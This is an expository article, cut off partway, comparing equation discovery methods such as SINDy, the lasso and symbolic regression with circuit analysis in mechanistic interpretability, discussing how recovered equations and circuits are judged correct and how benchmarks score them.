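# Equation discovery as a model for judging mechanistic explanations of neural networks

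## What do equation discovery and circuit analysis each try to recover?

Equation discovery uses computers to recover mathematical laws from measurements. A program receives data on how something behaves, such as a swinging pendulum or water flowing past a post, and returns an equation that reproduces the behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, has a similar aim, but its researchers try to work out the computation inside a trained neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They usually produce a circuit, a small part of the network that they think is responsible for one behaviour.

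In both equation discovery and circuit analysis, a wrong answer can look right. Control engineers have tested models of physical systems against data since the middle of the twentieth century, and astronomers did so long before them. The research programme that gave circuits their name began only in 2020, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Interpretability researchers can therefore draw on an older practice, but they have to decide which of its tests for equations to apply to circuits.

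### Equations from data

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. The state is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment, and a differential equation expresses the rule by giving the rate at which each number changes. Take an oscillation that slowly dies away. Two numbers, x and y, describe it, and they obey

dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y

dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

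When x is 1 and y is 0, x falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and y falls at a rate of 2. The terms with a 2 move the point (x, y) around the origin, and the terms with 0.1 pull it inward. One turn takes about 3.1 units of time and brings the point about 27% closer to the origin. These two equations determine the point's entire future path from any starting position.

Equation discovery works in the opposite direction, starting from a record of x and y and searching for the two lines. Most methods build on regression, which chooses a formula's coefficients to fit the data as closely as possible.

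Sparse regression takes the record, the rates of change (measured or estimated) and a library, which is a list of candidate terms. It returns a coefficient for every candidate, nearly all of them zero, and cannot find a term that is missing from the library. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, tried it on the oscillator above with a library of 21 terms: a constant and every product of x and y up to the fifth power. Their method, SINDy, repeatedly drops the terms with small coefficients and refits the rest. It kept x and y in both equations and set the other 19 terms to zero, giving dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y and dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y. SINDy recovered the support (the set of terms with non-zero coefficients) exactly, and every coefficient was within 2% of its true value.

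Symbolic regression takes examples of inputs and outputs, along with building blocks such as addition, multiplication and the sine function, and produces a formula. It doesn't need a list of finished terms. Traditionally, an evolutionary algorithm does the search by assembling candidate formulas, testing them, altering them and repeating this over many generations. Longer formulas can nearly always fit a little better, so researchers usually compare a range of results, from short and rough to long and accurate, and pick a compromise. Brunton and colleagues complained that this open-ended search took a lot of computation, scaled poorly to large systems and could overfit, fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern.

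System identification comes from control engineering. An engineer records a machine's inputs and outputs, sometimes choosing the inputs, and specifies a class of models, such as all linear models of a certain size. The procedure returns the model in that class that best balances fit against complexity, and the engineer then checks it on fresh data. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, the control theorist Lennart Ljung points out that a flexible enough class can always match the data already in hand, so the engineer has to bring some prejudice to the data, typically that nature is simple. Ljung considers the "true description" of the machine a convenient abstraction that modellers can rarely hope to reach, and thinks they do better to aim for reasonable approximations.

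### Circuits in networks

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one in three steps:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are lists of intermediate results. The functions contain numbers called weights, which were set during training and do not change with the input. The values of H₁ and H₂ for a given input are called activations. They vary with the input, but the same input always produces the same activations.

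A graph can represent a neural network, with a node for each operation and an arrow for each flow of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and two kinds of component do most of the computation. Attention heads move information between token positions, while blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the information at a single position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, so the final state is the initial encoding of the text plus the sum of these contributions. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph, a set of components and connections that jointly contribute to a behaviour.

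To find out which components contribute, researchers intervene on the network, changing one or more steps while it runs. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. In activation patching, as the guide to the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains it, they run the network on one input, overwrite a single activation with its value from a contrasting input, and measure how much the output changes. What counts as a circuit depends partly on these choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of the network that preserves much of its performance "under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure". According to *CircuitKIT*, using a different kind of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

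One of the simplest known circuits closes quotation marks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In Python a piece of text that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. The part of the network that handles this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

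- An early MLP computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

The researchers then froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, and the network still did the task. When they instead froze only the circuit's nodes, performance collapsed.

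### The two tasks side by side

Equation discovery and circuit analysis are sometimes combined. For example, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applies circuit discovery to a transformer that performs symbolic regression, and looks for the parts that produce a sine or a plus sign. But the two are usually applied in quite different situations.

| | Equation discovery | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
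| What researchers observe | Some of the system's variables, usually with noise | Every weight and every activation, without noise |
| What they can manipulate | Inputs and starting conditions at best; sometimes nothing | Any input, activation or weight |
| Form of the answer | An equation | A subgraph, with an account of what its parts compute |
| What would count as the truth | The law that governs the system, usually unknown | The network's own computation, available in full but with no agreed short version |

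An astronomer starts without the equation, whereas an interpretability researcher already has an exact formula for the network's output, given by its weights and architecture, but with millions or billions of coefficients. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) even adopts the axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones such as Newton's laws only in size. The researcher still needs a version that a person can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah) compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as its binary code. Researchers can read every weight, but doing so explains very little. Good fit alone counts for less than it does in physics, since the unexplained network fits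 itself perfectly, so a test of a circuit has to check what the shorter description leaves out.

The second big difference is that interpretability researchers have much better access to the system they study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an earlier note by Olah, lists their advantages over people who study brains: they can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, switch off or edit any neuron, and return later to exactly the same network. Many tests in equation discovery exist because scientists have to infer from observation what they cannot try out, as when astronomers cannot remove Jupiter to see what happens to Mars. Some of those tests may be redundant where direct experiments are easy.

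Experiments that are easy to run can still mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate. The measured effect then combines the head's contribution with the rest of the network's response. An experiment may also fail to distinguish two rival explanations of the same behaviour. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) presents a method for determining, before scoring any outputs, which candidate mechanisms a patching experiment can distinguish.

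The third difference is that assuming simplicity is better supported in physics than in neural networks. Brunton and colleagues' only assumption about the structure of their equations is that few terms matter, which they note is true of many physical systems. Nothing guarantees this in physics, but the assumption has a long record of success there that it lacks for networks. Ordinary training rewards accurate output, however tangled the computation that produces it. The quotation-mark circuit is small partly because Gao and colleagues trained the model to have sparse weights. Circuits in their weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in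 ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". An interpretability researcher who finds no small circuit therefore has to consider that there may be none, whereas a physicist who finds no short equation will probably suspect the data or the choice of variables.

### Four meanings of "correct"

Someone who calls an equation or a circuit correct may mean that it has the right parts, the right formula, the right predictions or the right causes. In practice, it can have some of these without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

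An equation has the right parts when it contains the same terms as the true equation, and a circuit has them when it contains the components that the network actually uses. An equation with the right terms can still have the wrong coefficients. In one test, Brunton and colleagues ran SINDy on noisy data from a system that settles into a steady oscillation. It identified all the correct terms, but the coefficients of the cubic ones were off by almost 8%.

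The gap between parts and formula is wider for circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretability into two phases, finding the responsible subgraph and interpreting it. A researcher could list all 12 nodes in the quotation-mark circuit without noticing that they find the opening mark and copy its type. Ablation helps less with interpreting the subgraph than with finding it. Hu and colleagues write that an ablation can show that a component is causally relevant without showing its causal role, because the same drop in performance is compatible with several accounts of what the component does. They recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and deriving from it which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

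Predictive accuracy is the easiest kind of correctness to check, and it may also be the easiest to overrate. Brunton and colleagues also studied a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals once the flow settles. When the data included the flow before it settled, SINDy returned equations with products of two variables, in agreement with fluid theory. When the data covered only the settled flow, it returned equations with products of three variables. In the settled flow, a third variable, z, stays close to x² + y², so a term like xz has nearly the same value as x(x² + y²). Both forms therefore describe the settled flow, and only observations away from it show that the cubic form is wrong.

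A correct prediction supports an explanation more strongly when it concerns something nobody has looked at yet. Another circuit described by Gao and colleagues tracks the nesting depth of a Python list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and produce the wrong closing bracket. The full network made this mistake, and so did similarly capable models with ordinary weights.

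A model can predict accurately without identifying causes. Brunton and colleagues draw an analogy to Kepler's ellipses, which describe where the planets go but not how a planet would respond to a push. Newton's laws do describe that response, which is why engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the Moon. An account of causes has to predict the effects of interventions correctly, and researchers can test this directly for circuits.

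For a network trained on scientific data, "causes" can mean the causes of its output or the causes at work in the world. In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability*, Alford, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 113,543 simulated three-planet systems to predict how long each would last before two planets came too close. They then used symbolic regression to turn the network into equations. Their most accurate equation also worked for five-planet systems, though with a systematic error when the planets were close together. In one of the simpler equations, the predicted time falls as the mass of the innermost planet rises and does not depend on the masses of the other two. The researchers saw no clear physical reason for using only that planet's mass, and they suspect an artefact of their rule that each derived variable may combine only two measured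 ones. Hu and colleagues would treat any mechanism found in such a network as a hypothesis about the world that needs independent evidence, since a network can predict its data well using a computation very different from the process that generated the data.

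## How does sparse regression decide which terms belong in an equation?

SINDy drops terms with small coefficients. This works well on clean data, but it can fail in ways that more data will not fix, and some of those failures are hard to notice from the fitted equation alone.

### SINDy on the Lorenz system

Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

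dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically soon drift apart. Multiplied out, the right-hand sides contain seven terms: −10x and 10y in the first equation, 28x, −xz and −y in the second, and xy and −(8/3)z in the third. SINDy has to find these seven from data, in the following steps:

1. Record the state. Brunton and colleagues simulated the system for 100 units of time and took x, y and z every 0.001 units, which gives about 100,000 snapshots.
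2. Obtain the rates of change. In this test the researchers calculated the rates and added random noise to them. With real measurements, one usually has to estimate them, for instance by subtracting the previous value from the next one and dividing by the time between the two.
3. Build the library matrix, Θ. It has one row per snapshot and one column per candidate. With every product of x, y and z up to the fifth degree there are 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 15 + 21 = 56 candidates.
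4. Fit all the candidates at once. The model is Ẋ ≈ ΘΞ, where Ẋ holds the rates and Ξ holds 56 coefficients for each of the three equations, 168 in total. Least squares picks the Ξ with the smallest total squared error. With noisy data, nearly all 168 coefficients come out non-zero.
5. Set every coefficient smaller in size than a threshold, λ, to zero.
6. Refit the remaining terms and return to step 5, until no more terms drop out.

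With noise of variance 1 in the rates of change, SINDy kept the seven correct coefficients and set the other 161 to zero. It estimated the coefficient whose true value is 28 as 27.998.

The researcher has to choose λ. If it is too low, spurious terms remain, and if it is too high, real ones disappear. Brunton and colleagues suggest trying a range of values, testing each model on data held back from the fit, and choosing the point where adding terms no longer improves accuracy much. Others use information criteria, formulas that balance fit against the number of terms.

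### What the deletion rule guarantees

The procedure always stops. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, proved that it settles within n rounds when there are n candidates, provided that no candidate is an exact combination of the others. The reason is simple: a deleted term never returns, so the set of terms can only shrink. They also worked out what the procedure minimises. For one equation, with rates ẋ and coefficients ξ, it is

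F(ξ) = ‖Θξ − ẋ‖² + λ²‖ξ‖₀

where ‖ξ‖₀ is the number of non-zero coefficients and the library matrix has been scaled to have norm 1. Each term costs a fixed λ², however large its coefficient. Every round lowers F until the set stops changing, and the result is a local minimum, meaning that no slight adjustment of the coefficients improves it. A different set of terms may still do better. The best set is also a point where the procedure would stop, but nothing guarantees that it gets there.

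One of Zhang and Schaeffer's examples shows why refitting matters. Of ten candidate terms, only the first three belong in the equation, each with a coefficient of 1. The data are slightly noisy and λ is 0.7.

| Candidate | True coefficient | First fit | Second fit | Third fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.60 | −0.10 | 0 |
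| 5 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.82 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 9, 10 | 0 | −0.42 to 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

After the first fit, false candidates 4 and 8 have larger coefficients than candidate 1, which is a real term, so no single threshold could separate the real terms from the false ones. But removing the four candidates with the smallest coefficients and fitting again brings the remaining false coefficients close to zero. A threshold of 0.9 would have permanently removed candidate 1 in the first round.

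Every coefficient that remains at the end is at least λ in size, so a real term with a smaller coefficient is lost even when the data are perfect. Whether a coefficient falls below λ depends on the units. Recording the Lorenz variables in units a tenth as large would make every reading ten times bigger and reduce the coefficients of xz and xy from 1 to 0.1 in size, while the other five would stay the same. The threshold of 0.8 that Zhang and Schaeffer used on this system would then delete both terms.

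### How the lasso can choose a decoy

The lasso is an older form of sparse regression that charges for the size of the coefficients instead of their number. It minimises

½‖Θξ − ẋ‖² + λ Σ|ξⱼ|

A computer can efficiently find the true minimum of this expression, an advantage over SINDy's step-by-step deletion. But the equation at that minimum may contain the wrong terms, and a small example shows why.

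Suppose that every column of the library is scaled to length 1, and that the true law is the sum of two uncorrelated columns, a and b, with equal positive coefficients. A third column, the decoy d, is not part of the law but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of a and b. The data contain no noise.

If the lasso used only a and b, the penalty would shrink each coefficient by λ and leave an error of λ(a + b). The decoy's overlap with that error is λ(0.6 + 0.6) = 1.2λ. At the minimum, a column with a coefficient of zero can have an overlap of at most λ with the remaining error, because otherwise adding a little of that column would lower the total. The decoy's overlap is larger than λ, so it enters the equation. If its correlations with a and b were 0.4, the overlap would be 0.8λ and the decoy would stay out.

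This calculation doesn't depend on the amount of data, so a longer recording doesn't help. Lowering λ shrinks the decoy's coefficient, which is about 0.7λ, but never makes it zero. In effect, one unit of the decoy replaces 0.6 units of a and 0.6 units of b, and contributes 1 instead of 1.2 to the sum that the lasso penalizes. The penalty causes the error, since plain least squares on the same clean data would give the decoy a coefficient of exactly zero. SINDy would therefore get this case right.

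Statisticians call the general rule the irrepresentable condition. For every column j outside the true set A, it requires

|ΘⱼᵀΘ_A(Θ_AᵀΘ_A)⁻¹ sign(ξ_A)| ≤ 1

If a and b had opposite signs in the law, the two contributions of 0.6 would cancel, and the regression would leave the decoy out of the equation.

Fattahi, Matni and Sojoudi (2019), in *Learning Sparse Dynamical Systems from a Single Sample Trajectory*, use a stricter version of the condition that ignores the signs and requires a margin, γ, below 1. They prove that for stable linear systems that meet this and some technical conditions, the lasso recovers exactly the right terms with high probability once the recording is long enough. Their bound on the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but it also grows with 1/γ² and with the inverse square of the smallest true coefficient, so halving that coefficient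 quadruples the bound.

Breaking the stricter condition doesn't always reduce accuracy. In simulations of power grids, 32 of 360 randomly generated cases broke it, and Fattahi and colleagues saw no significant loss. Polynomial libraries are harder because their columns closely resemble each other. For values of x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between x and x³ is 0.92.

### Scoring a recovered equation

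When researchers know the true equation, they can check every coefficient in the library. A false positive is a term that should be absent, and a false negative is a real term that the method missed. In a circuit, these correspond roughly to the errors that tests of minimality and completeness look for. Amaral, Grapiglia and Oishi (2026), in *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares*, define three scores:

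- Support accuracy is the share of all library coefficients that the method correctly makes zero or non-zero.
- The exact recovery rate is the share of repeated trials with no such mistake at all.
- Coefficient error is the distance between the true and estimated coefficients (the square root of the summed squared differences), divided by the size of the true ones.

Bad models can score high on support accuracy because most of the library's coefficients should be zero. For the Lorenz system, only 7 of the 168 coefficients should be nonzero, so an equation with no terms would score 161/168, or 96%.

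Coefficient error has a different weakness, which is that large coefficients dominate it. The largest coefficient in the Lorenz system is 28, so a model that omitted −y but had the other six terms exactly right would have an error of only 3.2%. In one noisy test, Zhang and Schaeffer recovered all seven terms with an error of 3.3%, so their model would score slightly worse than the one with a missing term.

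The exact recovery rate avoids both problems. But an equation with one tiny spurious term counts as a failure just as a completely wrong equation does, so the rate gives little information about how bad the failures are.

### How noise breaks recovery

When SINDy returns the wrong terms, the cause could be noise or the deletion of a correct term early on. In *Statistical Mechanics of Dynamical System Identification*, Klishin, Bakarji and colleagues (2025) removed the second possibility by scoring every possible set of terms, balancing its fit against its size. They limited the Lorenz library to the ten products up to degree two, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets per equation.

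When noise added to the measurements reached about 4% of the variables' natural spread, the set of terms {x, xz, yz} began to score better for dy/dt than the true set {x, y, xz}. The missing term, −y, contributes much less to dy/dt than 28x or xz does. Above about 6%, many wrong sets scored better than the true one, and the set that scored best depended on the particular random noise.

More data didn't fix this. A longer recording makes the scores vary less from one sample of noise to another, but each score settles at a value that depends on the noise level, and the true set's score may settle at a worse value than a rival's. With enough data, the method gives nearly all the probability to one set of terms, whether or not it is the right one. The coefficients' error bars also shrink around slightly wrong values, until they no longer include the true ones.

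Measurement noise causes problems mainly through the estimated rate of change. If each measurement has an error of typical size η and successive samples are Δt apart, subtracting two measurements taken 2Δt apart and dividing by that time gives an error of about η/(√2 Δt). With Δt = 0.01, that is 71 times η. Noise affects the library columns far less. Sampling less often reduces the amplification but eventually misses the system's fastest movements. Klishin and colleagues deliberately used the simplest way of estimating rates, so the 4% and 6% figures are specific to this set-up and are not general limits.

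The weak form of SINDy avoids estimating rates altogether. The researcher chooses a smooth function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window, multiplies the equation by it and integrates by parts:

−∫φ′(t) x(t) dt = Σ ξⱼ ∫φ(t) θⱼ(t) dt

Here θⱼ(t) is the value of the j-th candidate at time t. The derivative now applies to φ, which the researcher knows exactly, and the integrals average out much of the noise. Each window supplies one row of the regression, and the method then deletes small terms as before. But averaging can also blur fast changes in the system itself.

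Klishin and colleagues turned their analysis into a check that doesn't need the true equation. They fit a model and estimated the noise from the error it left. Then they treated the model as true, simulated it with more and more noise, and found the level at which the method no longer recovered it. If the real data are noisier than that, the result is not credible, because the method could not reliably have found this equation even if it were correct.

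Klishin and colleagues tried this on the Hudson Bay Company's records of hare and lynx pelts, a classic illustration of the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. They recovered those equations from a version of the data covering 1900 to 1920, and the model passed. Two older compilations, which begin in the 1840s, produced no model that passed. The 1900 to 1920 version is popular in textbooks and in tests of SINDy, but the team could not establish its exact source.

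### What the benchmarks report

Most papers on SINDy test a handful of familiar systems. In *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 70 chaotic ones, all with known polynomial equations. They reported coefficient error and the error in the predicted rates, but not how often each method found the right terms. In a footnote, they explain that small errors can come from many sources, including noise, poor tuning and an optimiser that stopped too early, and that it is often useful to penalise large coefficient errors more than small ones.

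These are good reasons not to rely on the recovery rate alone, but weaker reasons to omit it, since the other scores cannot replace it. Kaptanoglu and colleagues themselves point out that a model with many small spurious terms can predict the rates of change very accurately. Coefficient error detects more mistakes, but not all of them. In the Lorenz system, an error below 1% rules out a missing term but still allows a spurious one with a coefficient of 0.3.

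On clean data, the original SINDy algorithm regularly achieved coefficient errors below 1%. The lasso did clearly worse, quite possibly because polynomial candidates are strongly correlated, although added noise reduced its accuracy less than that of some competitors. The weak form gave better coefficients even without noise. With 1% noise, eight of the original algorithm's models could not produce any new trajectory that stayed bounded or even remotely resembled the real system. An exact search over sets of terms handled noise somewhat better than step-by-step deletion, as expected, since a wrong deletion is permanent, but it took much longer and its overall advantage was modest.

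Amaral and colleagues (2026) return to exact recovery, using data in which some snapshots are badly wrong. Their method discards the observations that fit worst and then runs SINDy on the rest. One bad snapshot can spoil up to three rows of the regression, so they discard three rows for each. When 20% of the snapshots are bad, they therefore fit the equation to only 40% of the rows. They tested six systems with 64 combinations of error size and error frequency, running 100 trials of each. They report that the method can recover the equation exactly and that its average support accuracy stays close to 1 in nearly all of these tests.

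These results look better than a user should expect on a new system, for two reasons. First, the library Amaral and colleagues used for the Lorenz system has 60 coefficients, so a run with one mistake still scores 0.98, and an average near 1 does not mean that most runs were free of mistakes. Second, they used the true coefficients to set λ, at no more than half the smallest one, and in the main tests they gave their method the true share of bad snapshots. Every method received the same λ, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but someone studying an unknown system would not know the smallest true coefficient. The researchers acknowledge this and claim no general guarantee that the method recovers the right terms.

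*Multi-Fidelity SINDy* (Zacchei, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) fits equations to recordings of unequal quality, using the weak form and giving noisier recordings less weight. In some tests, adding many noisy recordings worked at least as well as using only accurate ones. This can be consistent with the finding by Klishin and colleagues that more data cannot fix a noisy fit, because they estimated rates directly from neighbouring measurements, which the weak form does not do.

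### Keeping the terms that reappear

A spurious term often enters an equation because of an accident in one particular sample. Ensemble SINDy tries to expose such accidents by fitting the model many times, each time on a random selection of the data. For each candidate, the researcher calculates an inclusion probability,

pⱼ = (number of fits in which term j is non-zero) / (number of fits)

and keeps the terms for which pⱼ is above a chosen cut-off. The final coefficient is usually the median across the fits. In the tests by Amaral and colleagues, ensemble SINDy used 20 fits. If −y turned up in 19 of them and x²z in 3, a cut-off of 0.6 would keep the first and remove the second.

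A closely related procedure in statistics, stability selection, runs a method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the candidate terms selected in most of them. Kaptanoglu and colleagues fitted ten models on random halves of their data for each setting, and they highly recommend this kind of resampling, especially for noisy data.

Resampling removes errors that differ from sample to sample, but not errors that all the samples share. The decoy with a correlation of 0.6 would appear in nearly every lasso fit, because its correlations are much the same in every half of the data. Similarly, any selection of snapshots from the settled fluid flow in the previous section supports the wrong, cubic equation. A high inclusion probability is evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few data points, but it is not evidence that the term is real.

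A low inclusion probability can also be misleading. If x and x³ are nearly interchangeable in the data, half of the fits may contain one and half the other. Both terms would then fall below a cut-off of 0.6, even though the equation needs one of them.

### When the library lacks the true term

All the recovery results so far come from tests in which the library contained the right terms. Kaptanoglu and colleagues did this deliberately, so that the choice of library wouldn't affect their comparison of the algorithms. Zhang and Schaeffer tested SINDy on a system whose equations contain sines, using a library that included sines. SINDy recovered sin(y) with a coefficient of 1.0014, where the true value is 1.

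Without the right term, the regression still returns an equation, made from whatever best imitates the missing piece. Consider a pendulum whose acceleration is −sin θ, where θ is its angle in radians, and a library that contains only powers of θ up to the third. For angles spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best fit is

−0.998θ + 0.158θ³

Within that range, the formula is never off by more than about 0.001. Almost any realistic amount of noise would hide the difference, and resampling would keep returning the same two terms. But at an angle of 3 radians, close to upright, the true acceleration is −0.14, back down toward the pendulum's resting position, while the formula gives +1.26, in the opposite direction.

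A missing term tends to leave a pattern instead of random scatter in the error that remains after the fit, so checking this error may help detect one. But patterns have other causes: at low noise, Klishin and colleagues found strongly patterned errors even though the library contained every true term, because their estimated rates were slightly inaccurate.

A larger library is more likely to contain the terms an equation needs, but it also adds wrong terms that can imitate the right ones. Kaptanoglu and colleagues found that longer and more complicated equations were hardly more difficult to recover, as long as the library contained their terms. Brunton and colleagues tested a linear system in which x and y oscillate while shrinking at a rate of 0.1, and z shrinks at a rate of 0.3. SINDy recovered it with a library of degree two or three, but had difficulty at degree four or five. In that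 system x² + y² shrinks at a rate of 0.2 and its square at 0.4, so a mixture of the two can closely approximate z. Brunton and colleagues therefore suggest adding higher powers gradually and checking whether the equation stops changing.

Circuit analysis avoids part of this problem because researchers can list every attention head and MLP in a network, but they still have to choose the units of the explanation. If the network spreads one computation across parts of several heads, a search over whole heads will return a set of heads anyway, much as the polynomial library returned a cubic for the pendulum.

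## When has symbolic regression found the right formula?

Sparse regression could not find the pendulum's −sin θ when its library contained only powers. Symbolic regression could, because it builds its own terms, but this also makes its results harder to check. Researchers can compare a sparse equation with the true one coefficient by coefficient, but a formula from symbolic regression has no fixed list of terms, and the same function can be written in many ways, such as x(x + 1), x² + x and (x + ½)² − ¼.

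### How the search works

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as an expression tree. Variables and constants are the leaves, and every operation is a node that joins the branches below it. The tree for (x + y) × z has five nodes: x, y, z, the plus sign and the multiplication sign. The number of possible trees grows at least exponentially with the number of operations, so a program can try them all only when the formula is short.

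Most programs therefore sample. In genetic programming, the most common approach, the search goes roughly like this:

1. Generate a population of random trees and measure how well each one fits the data.
2. Make new trees from the better ones by changing an operation, replacing a branch or swapping branches between two trees.
3. Simplify the new trees and adjust their constants to fit the data.
4. Let good new trees replace poor old ones, and return to step 2.

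PySR, a free program that many recent studies use for comparison, runs this loop on several populations at once.

Because the search follows the error, it explores formulas similar to those that already fit well, even if those have the wrong structure. Success can then depend on where the data lie. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) gave two such programs 100 points from the function eˣ − x³. The share of successful runs changed when they shifted the interval the points came from.

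PySR returns a front of formulas, each more accurate than every shorter one. Suppose a run ends with these four:

| Nodes | Error | Drop in log error per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | – |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 2.65 |
| 11 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

One of PySR's selection rules first discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the smallest, which removes the first two rows. It then picks the remaining formula with the highest value in the last column, the one with seven nodes. The four extra nodes in the last row reduce the error by only 10%, which could easily come from fitting noise.

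### Searching with a language model

Language models have learned a lot of science from their training text, so they can suggest plausible formulas much faster than a search that makes random changes. In LLM-SR, an early system of this kind, the model writes a formula as a short Python function with blanks for the constants. A numerical routine fills in the constants, and the system includes the best earlier attempts in the model's prompt for the next one.

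In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which part of equation discovery a language model should do. They used 74 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and measured the share of predictions that came within 10% of the true value. PySR alone reached 92.2%. The share was 89.2% when a language model wrote the formulas itself, and 95.8% when it only chose the variables and operations for PySR to search. These differences are small compared with the variation between formulas, but the last method used only about 4% as much language-model text as LLM-SR.

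Newer systems let the model write and run its own analysis code. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, combined such agents with an evolutionary search, and one of their test problems shows why the analysis helps. The true law describes a population P whose growth rate rises and falls over time:

dP/dt = P(a + bP + c sin ωt)

When a system proposed exactly this form and left ω free, the standard fitting routine got stuck at a wrong frequency. This gave the correct formula a normalised error of 0.93 to 0.97, where always predicting the average gives 1, so a search that selects formulas by their error would normally discard it. The agents instead tried many values of ω, fitted the other constants at each one, and found the true value of about 0.776.

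### What counts as the same formula

Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula g as a symbolic recovery of the true formula f if one of these holds for all inputs:

f − g = c₀  or  f / g = c₁

where c₀ is any constant and c₁ is any constant except zero. They took the rule from SRBench, an influential benchmark from 2021 that reports recovery separately from accuracy. Suppose the truth is 2x² + 3x:

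- x(2x + 3) passes, because it is the same function.
- 2x² + 3x + 5 passes, because it differs only by a constant offset.
- 4x² + 6x passes, because it differs only by a constant factor.
- 4x² + 6x + 5 fails, because it needs a factor and an offset together.
- 2x² + 4x fails, although it has the right terms.

A computer algebra program checks the rule by trying to simplify the difference or ratio of the two formulas to a constant. The equality of two formulas is undecidable in general, so the program will sometimes fail to recognise a correct answer. Because unproven cases count as failures, the resulting recovery rate is a lower bound.

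Kahlmeyer and colleagues get an upper bound by evaluating both formulas at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100, and checking whether the difference or the ratio stays constant apart from rounding. This is an upper bound because formulas that pass at those points may still differ elsewhere. In their analysis the two bounds gave the same recovery rates, so they use only the numerical check, which is far faster.

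Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, use a different rule. They remove all the constants from both formulas and ask GPT-4o whether the remaining forms are equivalent, so 2x² + 4x would pass. The better rule depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to know whether growth levels off may care only about the form, while an engineer also needs the numbers. But a recovery rate means little unless readers know which rule was used, and the same will be true of claims that two circuits are the same.

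### Partial credit

Some wrong formulas are closer to the truth than others, and two scores try to measure how close. The Jaccard index compares the sets of distinct subexpressions, S for the true formula and T for the proposed one:

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

One measure of the similarity between two formulas runs from 0, when they share no parts, to 1, when they have all their parts in common. Another, the tree edit distance, is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one formula's tree into the other's. Dividing this distance by the total number of nodes in both trees gives a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means the trees are identical.

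Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate the Jaccard index and the scaled edit distance with the true formula (x + y) × z and the proposal (x + y) + z. The formulas share four subexpressions (x, y, z and x + y), and each has one of its own, the complete formula, so the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. Changing one node, from multiplication to addition, turns one tree into the other. Each tree has five nodes, so the scaled edit distance is 1/10.

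This is a near miss by both scores, yet when x, y and z are all 10, the true value is 200 and the proposal gives 30. The Jaccard index also depends on how a program writes the formula. If the program first flattens (x + y) + z into x + y + z, the subexpression x + y disappears and the index falls to 3/6. Formulas with nearly equal values can also score as very different. The cubic that approximated the pendulum in the previous section has almost the same values as −sin θ over the range of the data, but they share only the subexpression θ.

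### What ERBench found

ERBench has a public set of 10,000 formulas for developing programs and a secret set of 1,000 for testing them. Users request data generated from the secret formulas, run their own program and submit its answers. The website shuffles the problems, data points and variables for every request, accepts each request once and returns only average scores. These measures make it hard to work out the answers by repeated guessing.

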